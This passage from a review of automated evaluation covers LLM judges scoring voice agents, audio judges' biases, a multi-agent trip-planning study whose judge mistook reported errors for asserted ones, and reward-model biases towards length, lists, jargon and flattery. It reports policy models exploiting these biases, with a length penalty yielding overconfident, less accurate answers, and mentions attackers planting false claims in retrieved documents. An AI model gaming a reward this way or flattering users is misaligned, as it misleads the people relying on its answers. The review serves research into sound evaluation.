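The judges were far more lenient about whether the voice agent still reached the customer's goal after a recognition error, with ratios from 0.117 to 0.265. Most of the recognition errors affected names, phone numbers, order numbers and email addresses. These are hard to check by reading, because a wrong email address usually looks as plausible as the right one. The annotators had the ideal conversation for comparison, and if the judges didn't, that could explain much of the gap.

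The size of the gap also depends on the annotator. In one version of the telecom test, the baseline annotator's score was 0.061 and a second annotator's was 0.273, close to the two judges' scores.

Another likely cause is disagreement about what counts as success. The study took its measures from the benchmark described in *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026). In some of the benchmark's telecom tasks, the customer's SIM card is locked and the voice agent isn't allowed to unlock it, so the agent should transfer the customer to a person. The judges gave contradictory verdicts on such calls. In one run, the judge passed a voice agent for resolving the task "to the best of its ability", but in another it failed an agent for similar conduct because a transfer had been necessary.

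Purwar and Choudhary rewrote the prompt to name a locked SIM as a valid reason for a transfer. This settled two of the disputed cases, but three still got split verdicts. The new wording still required "a satisfactory resolution" as well as a justified transfer, so a judge that read it strictly could fail the voice agent. GPT-5 tended to be too lenient and passed most transfers, including some that should have failed. Its pass rates were up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's, with the largest gaps in telecom voice calls. These errors affect hard tasks most, because those are more likely to end in a transfer.

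A judge can't settle this without knowing what the voice agent was able to do. One remedy is to compare its actions with a prescribed list, but a strict comparison also makes mistakes. It marks "2+1" as wrong if the list has "1+2". In one retail test, the simulated customer lost interest in a product early, so the voice agent never looked it up, and the comparison failed the call because the lookup was on the list. Purwar and Choudhary propose giving a language model both the list and the log of actions, and letting it decide which steps the conversation required.

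### Who was stricter about safety

The judges were much stricter than the human annotator on safety, although Singh and colleagues conclude that "Humans are stricter on safety." By the paper's own definitions, both safety measures count how often the voice agent did the safe thing, such as getting the customer's confirmation before a cancellation or a charge, so a higher score is better for the agent. The human-to-judge ratios on both measures were above 3 in every version of the telecom test. The annotator credited the agent with confirming 99% of irreversible actions, while the judges credited it with about 20%.

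This mistake could lead a company to have people review the wrong calls. If the judges are too strict, people need to review the calls that failed, many of which may be fine, rather than look for dangerous actions in the calls that passed, as they would if the judges were too lenient.

It is harder to say who was right. All three annotators gave telecom high safety scores, 0.78 or above, so one lenient annotator doesn't explain the gap. Singh and colleagues suspect that the locked SIM cards are again the cause, since a judge may treat a safe transfer as a failure.

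Another possibility is that the judges and the annotators followed different rules for calls with nothing to confirm. Many of the telecom faults are caused by a phone setting such as airplane mode, so fixing them may not require a confirmation. Suppose 80 of 100 calls involve no irreversible action, and the voice agent confirms properly in the other 20. A judge that scores the 80 calls 0 will average 0.20, while an annotator who scores them 1, or leaves them out, will average 1.00, even though the two agree on all 20 confirmations.

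Some of the other scores suggest that the counting did go wrong somewhere. Recovering from an error takes at least one turn, so GPT-4.1's average of 0.415 turns should be impossible, unless it entered zero for calls with no recovery. In one version of the test, a human annotator's average for confirmations requested when required was also impossible, at 1.043, because a share can't exceed 1. Anyone can catch errors like these without a second set of scores by checking which values the definition allows.

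Like Park's comparison of the share of calls rated good, these ratios don't show whether the judges and annotators agreed about the same conversations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement only on averages and recommend comparing individual conversations next.

### Telling the judge what each party heard

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), from the business software company ServiceNow, deals more directly with the problem of who heard what. In its 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight, a simulated caller speaks aloud to a voice agent. The team tested 12 voice agents.

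For a cascade, the judge's prompt states that the caller's lines came from speech recognition. In its example, the caller said "Kin" but the transcript has "Kim", and the judge should not penalise the voice agent for acting on "Kim". Speech-to-speech voice agents take in sound and answer in sound without a separate transcript. For these, the judge gets the words the simulated caller intended to say, and the prompt makes the agent responsible for mishearing them. An agent that is unsure should ask the caller to confirm.

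The notes also cover the voice agent's own lines. If a caller reacts oddly to a line that looks correct, the judge of a cascade should consider an audio error before marking the line as confusing. Tags in the transcript mark where one speaker probably cut the other off, so the judge doesn't penalise the voice agent for leaving a sentence unfinished.

A transcription error doesn't always excuse a cascade's mistake, however. If the transcript contains two versions of a booking code, or the caller has said that an earlier read-back was wrong, there is good reason to suspect a mishearing. A voice agent that then changes a record without checking gets the lowest rating for faithfulness, even if the code it used matches the latest transcript.

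These notes make the verdict fairer to the language model, but a misheard caller is stuck whichever program made the mistake. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore also compare the final state of the database with the state the scenario should have produced. This check needs no judge, and any wrong, missing or extra change fails the call. A separate measure records whether speech recognition got names and codes right. Across the seven cascades, average accuracy on names and codes correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

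A voice agent can leave the database correct and still misstate a fee or read out the wrong code. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech system, left the database in the right state in 73.9% of trials but passed all the accuracy checks in only 46.7%. Those checks cover the database, faithfulness to policies and facts, and the sound of the agent's speech.

For the last of these, Gemini 3 Flash, a model that accepts audio, compares a recording of the voice agent with the text the language model wrote, focusing on codes, dates and amounts. A speech-to-speech system has no such text, so Gemini instead gets the caller's words and the results of database searches, and checks whether the voice agent pronounces the names and numbers in them correctly. A call passes if at least 95% of the scored turns are correct.

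### Checking the judges and the simulated callers

Bogavelli and colleagues developed each judge in five stages. They defined the measure and its rating scale, wrote a prompt, built a set of practice conversations that included deliberate failures, revised the prompt where models disagreed, and compared candidate models on the practice set. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate on faithfulness (83.9%), GPT-5.2 on conciseness (92.3%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro on speech (91.2%). For speech, however, Bogavelli and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.1% and cost much less to run.

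In the third stage, three models labelled the practice conversations, and a person stepped in only when they disagreed. If all three made the same mistake, it was treated as the correct answer, and the later stages would have favoured a judge that repeated it.

In the final test, two linguists labelled 63 fresh conversations for each measure. The judges' kappa with the linguists ranged from 0.777 to 0.845, and the linguists' kappa with each other ranged from 0.740 to 0.825. The judges therefore agreed with the linguists about as well as the two linguists agreed with each other.

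But for the three measures that use text, the linguists saw the verdicts and reasoning of all three candidate models before giving their own. They didn't know which model had produced which, and Bogavelli and colleagues explain that people struggle to find subtle failures in long transcripts without such help. Still, a linguist who has read a persuasive explanation is more likely to agree with it, and two linguists who have read the same explanation are more likely to agree with each other. The lowest figure, 0.777 for speech, avoids this problem because those linguists had only the audio and the intended text. Having another group label some of the text conversations unaided would show how much the help raised the other figures.

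The kappas for the text measures also count near misses on a three-point scale as partial agreement. On a pass-or-fail scale, the kappa for whether the voice agent moved the conversation forward drops from 0.845 to 0.664. The linguists' kappa with each other was only 0.553, so the question may be vague.

The simulated callers needed checking too. In runs with four of the systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to repeat 12.0% of trials because the caller had made a mistake. Of 714 trials that the main check flagged, the caller had hung up too early in 63.9% and had made a choice that contradicted its instructions in 52.9%, with both errors in some trials. If a caller gives a booking code and immediately hangs up, the voice agent can't use the code, and the database check would count the unfinished task as the agent's failure.

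Repeating those trials is sensible, but it could hide some real failures. A voice agent that wrongly tells a caller that everything is done may cause her to hang up early. If the check classifies this as the caller's error, the repeat replaces a call that failed because of the voice agent. Comparing the share of repeated trials for each system would help show whether this happens.

### Letting the judge listen

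A judge given the call audio can catch a garbled code, but it can also respond to features of the audio that shouldn't matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges by changing the volume, content and emotional delivery of recordings. The judges consistently preferred louder audio and favoured speech packed with content more strongly than human listeners did. These effects were clearest when a judge compared two recordings, and scoring one recording at a time often hid them.

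A judge with access to audio may still rely on the text instead. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) put wrong reference answers into the prompts of such judges. GPT-Audio followed the wrong reference up to 99% of the time in one set of tests and at most 27% in another. The speech check in EVA-Bench carries this risk because the judge of a cascade receives the intended text along with the recording and could approve the recording without really using it. The judge's agreement with linguists who listened (a kappa of 0.777) is good evidence that this doesn't usually happen. A more direct test would be to swap a letter in the recorded code and see whether the verdict changes.

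Audio doesn't always improve the verdict. In *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026), a judge that read only transcripts matched or beat one that heard the audio on two collections of spoken answers. Audio is most useful for questions that depend on sound, such as whether the caller heard the right code. A good transcript and a log of the voice agent's actions are probably enough to judge whether it followed the refund policy.

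### When people may be the wrong standard

All these tests treat agreement with people as the goal. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on a different task, labelling 2,560 messages from an AI service for teachers. Three trained people and five language models could give each message several of 72 labels, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". Liu and colleagues measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number that either had used. If one chose "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and the other chose only "Grading", their agreement would be 1/2.

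The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard. Liu and colleagues then showed pairs of label sets to an education researcher who hadn't taken part in the coding and didn't know who had produced which set. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, the researcher chose the person's labels 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference well within what chance would produce.

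The people sometimes agreed on a reading that the expert rejected. They applied the label for English language skills sparingly and fairly consistently, with an overlap of 0.48. But when only a model or only a person had applied that label, the expert supported its use 61% of the time for models and 30% for people. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adjusting support to students' levels, the expert supported 27% of such uses by models and 86% by people. Each label typically had only about 18 disputed cases, so the individual percentages are rough.

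Agreement with people was still somewhat informative. The three models that overlapped most with the human coders, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also did best with the expert. Claude Opus won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 won fewer than 40%. Low agreement was a reasonable sign of a weak model, but it exaggerated the good models' shortcomings.

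The study relied on a single expert, and Liu and colleagues accept that another might have agreed with the human coders, so a panel would be better. Blinding also removes only the expert's bias towards people or machines. It doesn't restore evidence missing from a transcript.

This method would suit Sprinklr's safety scores. Reviewers could take the telecom calls on which the annotators and the judges disagreed most, with both verdicts unlabelled, and work from the recording and the log of actions. For each cancellation or charge, they would look for the moment the customer agreed to it. Whether a customer agreed is much clearer than whether a teacher's message is about English skills, and a few dozen calls would probably show whether the voice agent was confirming nearly every action or only a fifth of them.

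## A multi-agent experiment: a judge that counted reported errors as errors

An automated judge can be consistent and still measure something other than what its users intend. *Hallucination as Context Drift* (Rodrigues, 2026) reported that a team of AI agents made more false statements when its members shared everything they knew. The paper's second version withdraws that claim because the judge had treated agents that reported a teammate's error as if they had made it themselves.

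### Three AI agents plan a trip

In the first version, three AI agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, planned a trip together. A planner drew up the itinerary, a booking agent handled flights and hotels, and an advisor covered the weather and local tips. Rodrigues gave each agent faulty information. The booking agent had airport codes for the wrong city, the advisor had the weather for the wrong month, and the planner was missing the last two days of the schedule.

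Some teams exchanged only the messages the task required. In others, each AI agent broadcast everything it had on the task to its teammates at every step. An automated judge checked up to eight outputs per trial against the true details of the trip and flagged any that contradicted them. The share flagged, which the paper called the hallucination rate, was 49.2% without broadcasting and 65.8% with it.

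Rodrigues called this contamination and concluded that the booking agent's wrong city had spread until all three AI agents were asserting it. The difference was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0022), and two runs of the judge on the same 20 outputs agreed with a kappa of 0.79. But the judge could have misread the same sentences in both runs, so this agreement doesn't show that its judgments were correct.

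Rodrigues also converted a summary of each AI agent's context into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the lists were. Broadcasting brought them closest together. But two contexts that both discuss Lisbon will probably look similar on this measure, whether the AI agents plan to go there or are arguing about it, so the result is weaker evidence than it seemed that the team had converged on the wrong city.

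### Reporting an error and making one

Suppose the trip is to Barcelona, but the booking agent's record has Lisbon. The planner correctly reports the error, writing, "The booking record has Lisbon, but the trip is to Barcelona." A judge that looks for anything incompatible with the facts finds "Lisbon" where the destination should be Barcelona, and flags the planner for the error it reported.

Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Scoring should depend on whether an output asserts the wrong value, by stating it or planning on it, or only attributes it to another source. The judge's mistake resembles a lexical trigger, because the planner loses a mark for the word "Lisbon" whatever the planner meant by it. It differs from the misattribution that bad audio causes, because it can happen even when the log lists the right speaker for every message.

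Content moderation has the same problem, since people who correct a false claim usually have to repeat it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could distinguish social media replies that use misinformation from those that mention it to correct it. GPT-4 misclassified 23.4% of the mentions as uses. When asked only to detect misinformation, it flagged 10.2% of the corrections. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced these errors.

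A judge that doesn't distinguish reporting an error from making one also gives a planner a better score for noticing the conflict and saying nothing than for warning its teammates. A company that used such scores to decide how its AI agents should communicate would tend to choose the arrangement in which they hide their disagreements.

### How Rodrigues audited the score

Rodrigues repeated the experiment for a revision of the paper, and the original judge again measured a large increase under broadcasting, of 26.5 percentage points. This time the AI agents' outputs had been saved, and the audit began with reading them. Flagged outputs turned out to be reporting the conflict.

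Rodrigues then wrote an analysis plan before any new judge evaluated an output. Someone who already has the labels can easily choose the definition of an error that gives the neater result, even without meaning to. The plan was kept in a private repository, so outsiders have to ask for the repository's history to verify its date.

Next, three language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba labelled 1,832 saved outputs. None of these companies made the models behind the AI agents, so no judge was grading its own family's writing. The judges received six facts about each task and chose one of four labels for how the output treated each fact. The examples here are invented:

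| Label | Meaning | Example, for a trip to Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | The output states a wrong value or plans on it | "I've booked the flights to Lisbon." |
| Attributed | A wrong value appears only as what another source says | "The booking record says Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." |
| Asserted correct | Every value given is right | "We arrive in Barcelona on Monday." |
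| Absent | The output doesn't address the fact | "Bring comfortable shoes." |

If more than one label fitted, each judge had to use the one highest in the table. A planner that reports the conflict but still reserves a hotel in Lisbon is therefore labelled as asserting the wrong destination. Each judge had to quote a few words of evidence for every wrong or attributed value, which makes the labels easier for a person to check. The final label was the one chosen by a majority of the three judges, whose agreement was fairly high, with a kappa of 0.763.

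Each fact gets exactly one label, so the errors add up:

mentioned errors = asserted errors + attributed errors

The same sum works for the change that broadcasting caused. For the Haiku teams planning trips, it was

+0.1996 = −0.0208 + 0.2204

These figures are shares of all the facts checked. With six facts per output, broadcasting added about 1.2 mentions of a wrong value to the average output, while the number of asserted errors fell slightly. The 95% interval for the change in asserted errors ran from −0.0458 to +0.0041, so the fall could be chance, but any increase was probably small.

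The destination is the clearest example. Rodrigues looked at 50 outputs from teammates that had received the booking agent's wrong city. The teammates attributed the city to another source in 49 outputs and asserted it in none. This doesn't prove that teammates never assert such an error, particularly as the 50 outputs came from only ten trials. AI agents running on Meta's Llama 3.3 did slightly worse, asserting the wrong destination in two of 40 outputs.

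Judges that hardly ever used the label "asserted wrong" would have produced much the same result, however far the error had spread. Rodrigues ruled this out with a positive control, a comparison in which the right answer is known in advance. It compared teams that started with correct information with teams in which an AI agent was told to state a wrong value. The asserted score was 0.005 for the correctly informed teams and 0.12 higher for the others, so the judges did register assertions. The control doesn't show that they would notice a planner quietly adopting the booking agent's city, the error behind the contamination claim.

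### Why the first runs could not be re-scored

The re-score covers only the revision's runs because Rodrigues had saved only summaries of the first version's. A hallucination rate of 65.8% could come from three AI agents planning a trip to Lisbon or from two of them objecting to it, so the summaries can't show whether the first teams really adopted the wrong city.

Summaries in words can lose the same information. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores the memory "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." A later step could give Alice access she never had, and a judge that saw only the memory couldn't tell that it began as hearsay. Kwon's checking program flagged five of eight memories that mem0, a memory system for AI agents, had made from such hearsay, but about one in four of the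 program's flags on real output is a false alarm.

Even with the full text, a search for phrases such as "according to" would miss many attributions. Kwon built word lists for negation and attribution and tested them on documents that hadn't been used to improve the lists. The negation list found 94% of the cases, but the attribution list found only 49%, because there are many ways to say that a claim came from someone else.

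In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should keep the whole record of a test, including the grader's input, rubric and decision. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent serves simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that the more capable agents failed relatively often. They then used language models to examine the logs for grading mistakes, and checked each case by hand.

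Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, for instance, the "correct" actions were inconsistent with the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an AI agent could pass five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the pass rates alone would have made the agents look about half as reliable as they were.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a related guide, recommends deciding the purpose of an analysis before starting. That purpose can be as basic as answering the question, "Can I trust that the evaluation worked as intended?" Rodrigues could answer it for the revision because the outputs still existed. Other researchers still have to ask for the files to repeat the work, but the files are due to go into a public archive.

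### What is still uncertain

No person has checked the new labels yet. People are due to label 120 outputs, but until they do, "none of 50" means only that no majority of the three judges found an assertion in any of the 50.

A similar check in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) gave encouraging results. The paper tests defences against attackers who plant false claims in the documents an AI system searches. Its judge, a DeepSeek model, classified each answer as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it or unclear. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 98 of 100 answers. The other two answers hedged the claim with wording such as "some studies suggest", which the judge labelled as endorsement and the annotators as unclear.

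All the evidence also comes from one test setup, whose instructions encouraged AI agents to point out conflicts. In November 2026 Rodrigues ran 40 new trips for each condition, with and without those instructions. Broadcasting increased attributed errors either way, so the instructions weren't the only reason for the increase.

The new results for asserted errors were less clear. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, judged the trials. With the original instructions, broadcasting lowered the rate from 12.6% to 7.6% if a fact counted as asserted wrong only when both judges marked it that way. If one judge was enough, broadcasting raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The plan was to use the less favourable of the two results if they conflicted, so Rodrigues doesn't claim that the new trials confirm the earlier result.

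Re-judging the revision's outputs also produced some small increases. With the Haiku teams, one of 12 combinations of judge and prompt showed a 2.5-point rise in asserted errors. With the Llama teams, Claude Opus 5.5 found a 4.4-point rise when it split each output into separate claims and checked who was making them. Broadcasting may therefore spread some errors, though far fewer than the first version reported.

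Some of the 12 combinations failed for a simpler reason. Sonnet often wrote out its reasoning first and hit a length limit before it finished its answers, and under the plan, a missing answer counted as no error. With one prompt, 442 of 648 replies lacked at least one readable answer, and broadcasting appeared to reduce mentions of wrong values. The saved replies show that this apparent reduction came from a fault in the scoring, which nobody could have detected from the score alone.

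### Why a better model would not have fixed it

The original judge had in effect counted asserted and attributed errors together. When Rodrigues combined the new judges' labels for the two, most of the original increase came back, so the original judge's mistake didn't come from poor reading comprehension. A more capable model might guess that the user cares only about what the planner believes, but it might also take the question literally, and you couldn't tell from the score which it had done.

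Newer models had the same problem on another task. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in source documents and had language models answer questions from the altered versions. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the answers with the original documents and flagged any factual error. Some answers avoided the planted claim and said the evidence was inconsistent. The judges flagged these answers in 46 of 51 verdicts.

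If the aim was to find answers that had adopted the planted claim, all 46 flags were false alarms. But when a person reviewed 25 apparent false alarms from across the study, none was clearly a mistake by the judge. In 22 the answer contained some other error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. The judges had looked for any error, as instructed, while the labels covered only one particular error.

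Using the right question doesn't require more calls, since Rodrigues's four-label prompt takes one per output, the same as the old kind of judge. The prompt doesn't measure everything a user might care about. A team that argues about the destination and never finishes the plan has still failed, but that failure belongs in a separate measure of task completion.

The old question can be even more misleading with more capable AI agents. Rodrigues ran 16 trips per condition with Claude Opus 5.5 in all three roles and as the judge. Broadcasting cut asserted errors from 15.6% of the facts to 1.8%, while mentions of wrong values rose from 34.5% to 57.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, used as a second judge, found the same pattern, though no person has checked these labels either. A developer who had only the old score would have turned broadcasting off, even though it had removed most of the team's asserted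 errors.

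## Reward models: preferring lists, length and jargon more than people do

The judge in Rodrigues's experiment answered a written question, so Rodrigues could find the fault in the question and write a better one. A reward model has no written question to correct, because it learns from choices between pairs of answers, and it can learn to reward things that nobody meant it to.

### How a habit in the data earns points

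The logistic function converts A's score minus B's into P(A over B), the probability that a person prefers A. If the person who compared them chose A, the penalty for the pair is −ln P(A over B). Training adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty.

Suppose a person chose A, but the model gives A one point and B two. The formula puts the chance of choosing A at 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. Training therefore nudges A's score up and B's down. If A later leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the penalty only 0.31, so the pair then has less influence on training. The nudges also raise the scores of other answers that resemble A, whether the similarity is in being correct or in having bullet points.

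To see how bullet points could earn reward by themselves, imagine a crude reward model that detects only whether an answer is a list, and adds w points if it is. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When one answer was a list and the other wasn't, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. The crude model's penalty is smallest when the formula gives the same 65.5%, which happens at

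w = ln(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

The model now adds 0.64 points to every list, whatever is in it. Anyone who uses it to pick the better answer will get the list every time, although people chose the list only about two-thirds of the time.

A real reward model also processes the content, which should make w smaller. If people chose lists because the lists covered more, a model that measured coverage perfectly would not need to add points for the format. But coverage is hard to measure and bullet points are easy to detect, so the model can give the bullet points some of the credit.

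### Five features and 1,500 human judgements

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user. Like Observe.AI, they used counterfactual pairs. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

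To limit the effect of unintended changes, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any general polish from GPT-4o should be in both.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, for a total of 1,500 judgements. Paid online workers judged four of the features. The vagueness questions were about language-technology research, so three of the authors judged those. They had the expertise, but they also knew what the study was about.

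The study covered four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset. On average, they chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Their choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time across the five features, and more than 50% of the time for jargon and for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this conflict rate miscalibration.

The 89.5% is the most striking figure but the least worrying, because the reward models didn't favour lists more than people did in this test. People chose the structured versions about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs.

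People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, so the gap for length is real. The reward models chose the technical version in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. Two raters choosing at random at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices about jargon predicted people's choices no better than chance.

For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version at a rate similar to people's, yet conflicted with them on 40.6% of the pairs.

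Three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from the reward models. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. They disagreed with people most often on length and vagueness. A company that uses both kinds of judge would have to test each one, because a reward model can handle flattery reasonably well when an LLM judge does not.

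The problem has persisted in newer models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. The order of the answers and styles typical of particular language models also affected the scores.

The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority, compared with 56 of 98 for vagueness. If people in general split 60 to 40 on a pair, a majority of three people picked at random will back the less popular answer 35% of the time. Even a judge that always chose the more popular answer would count as wrong in those cases, so the conflict rate for length probably overstates the reward models' errors.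 But this noise pulls people's choices towards an even split, so it doesn't explain why they chose the longer version in only a third of pairs.

### Training the preference away

Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by creating new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model further on these pairs, with the answer people had preferred still labelled as better. They used 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature.

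The average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with the feature halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results differed a lot between features:

| Feature | Change in conflict rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
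| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The small rises for sycophancy and structure could be chance, but there is good reason to expect some overcorrection. The feature is always on the losing side of the new pairs, so the model can learn that it is bad rather than irrelevant. This works for jargon, which people mostly disliked, but a penalty on lists makes the model disagree more with people who like them.

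*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a pair of answers less weight in training if the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one depends heavily on surface features, such as formatting or tone. It tests this by changing those features in the chosen answer and measuring how much the lead changes. It has to keep retesting as the reward model learns, because weights calculated before training made the results worse than no correction at all.

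On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the method raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and a larger one's from 49.8% to 54.4%. These are large gains, but the small model still does no better than random guessing, which would score 50%.

### When one correction creates another problem

All of these tests use existing answers, but reward models are mainly used to train other models, which then write new answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a model prevented from exploiting one reward-model bias during training may exploit another instead.

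They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with scores from a leading reward model, and subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They tried three penalties and trained four copies of the model with each:

| | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
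| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But under the larger penalty, the model got more of the open questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only answer length and the multiple-choice test would have missed these problems.

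Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the cause is hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, and earlier research found that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. With a length penalty, dropping the caveat can therefore raise the score both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for most of the damage. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 with the larger penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only four. Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher drove the change. The accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29 to 52%, and they trained only one model, using one training set and one reward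 model. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty did unmeasured harm, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

They also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model picked one. Huang and colleagues' 2025 correction estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the estimate. Across all answers to a set of general questions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, so length seemed to have almost no effect.

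But a reward model is only used to choose between answers to the same question. Within questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and score rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The two measures can differ because some questions get both longer answers and higher scores. On maths problems, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

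The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a pattern in the reward model's internal activity that correlates with length. On the general questions, it weakened the link between length and score among answers to the same question for all five reward models. It improved the choices of four of them but worsened those of the fifth. The comparison may have slightly favoured this correction, because several of its developers also ran the comparison, and they used Huang and colleagues' method at a single setting without tuning it for each reward model.

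Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. Rewarding brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

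The paper also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a corrected reward model will improve the model it's used on, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one model and harm another, depending on what each tends to write before training. So a developer has to use the corrected scores to train a model or select its answers, and then measure correctness along with features the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a second starting model.

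None of the 30 published works in the survey reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better results after training or selection, but did not measure the likely side effects.

Correcting several features together may help. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects which features to correct for each new dataset. Averaged across five reward models, one version raised scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. But if the proof is right, benchmark gains can't show how a model trained on the corrected scores would behave.

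### When a longer answer is better

Removing all credit for length would also be a mistake, because some questions need long answers. Someone who asks how to appeal a parking fine, for example, needs the steps, the deadline and the address.

Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence of this from other research. Reward scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and one study found that the rise levels off after about 100 tokens. We would want roughly the same from a good judge, since the first few details usually help more than the twentieth.

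Crude corrections can remove this useful signal. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers had no advantage, and on one dataset the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Bu and colleagues later measured a drop of only 3.2 points for the same method on the same dataset, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But they found that this method and another that separates length from quality more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

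Bu and colleagues' own method lets the value of length depend on the question. A GPT-4o judge preferred answers from a model trained with this method in 37% of comparisons and answers from a model trained without the correction in 28%, with the rest tied. The corrected model's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. These results come from a single training run, and the researchers didn't check for substitution, but the approach fits the problem better than a fixed penalty for every word.

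### Searching for shortcuts nobody has listed

A developer can measure side effects only for features that somebody has thought of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these features. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false, such as "the answer has more than five list items". UNMASK runs these programs over the data, keeps the patterns that occur with one label much more often than chance would predict, and then tests them on data it had set aside.

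A model may not use a pattern that appears in the data, so for text classifiers, UNMASK also edits the pattern out of a text and checks whether the model's prediction changes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only six.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search, but not this last step, on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. The search found several familiar features without being given a list of what to look for. Length and formatting dominated in one of the benchmark's six parts, and markdown headers stood out in the part on factual accuracy. In the maths part, opening an answer the way a teacher would correlated with the label.

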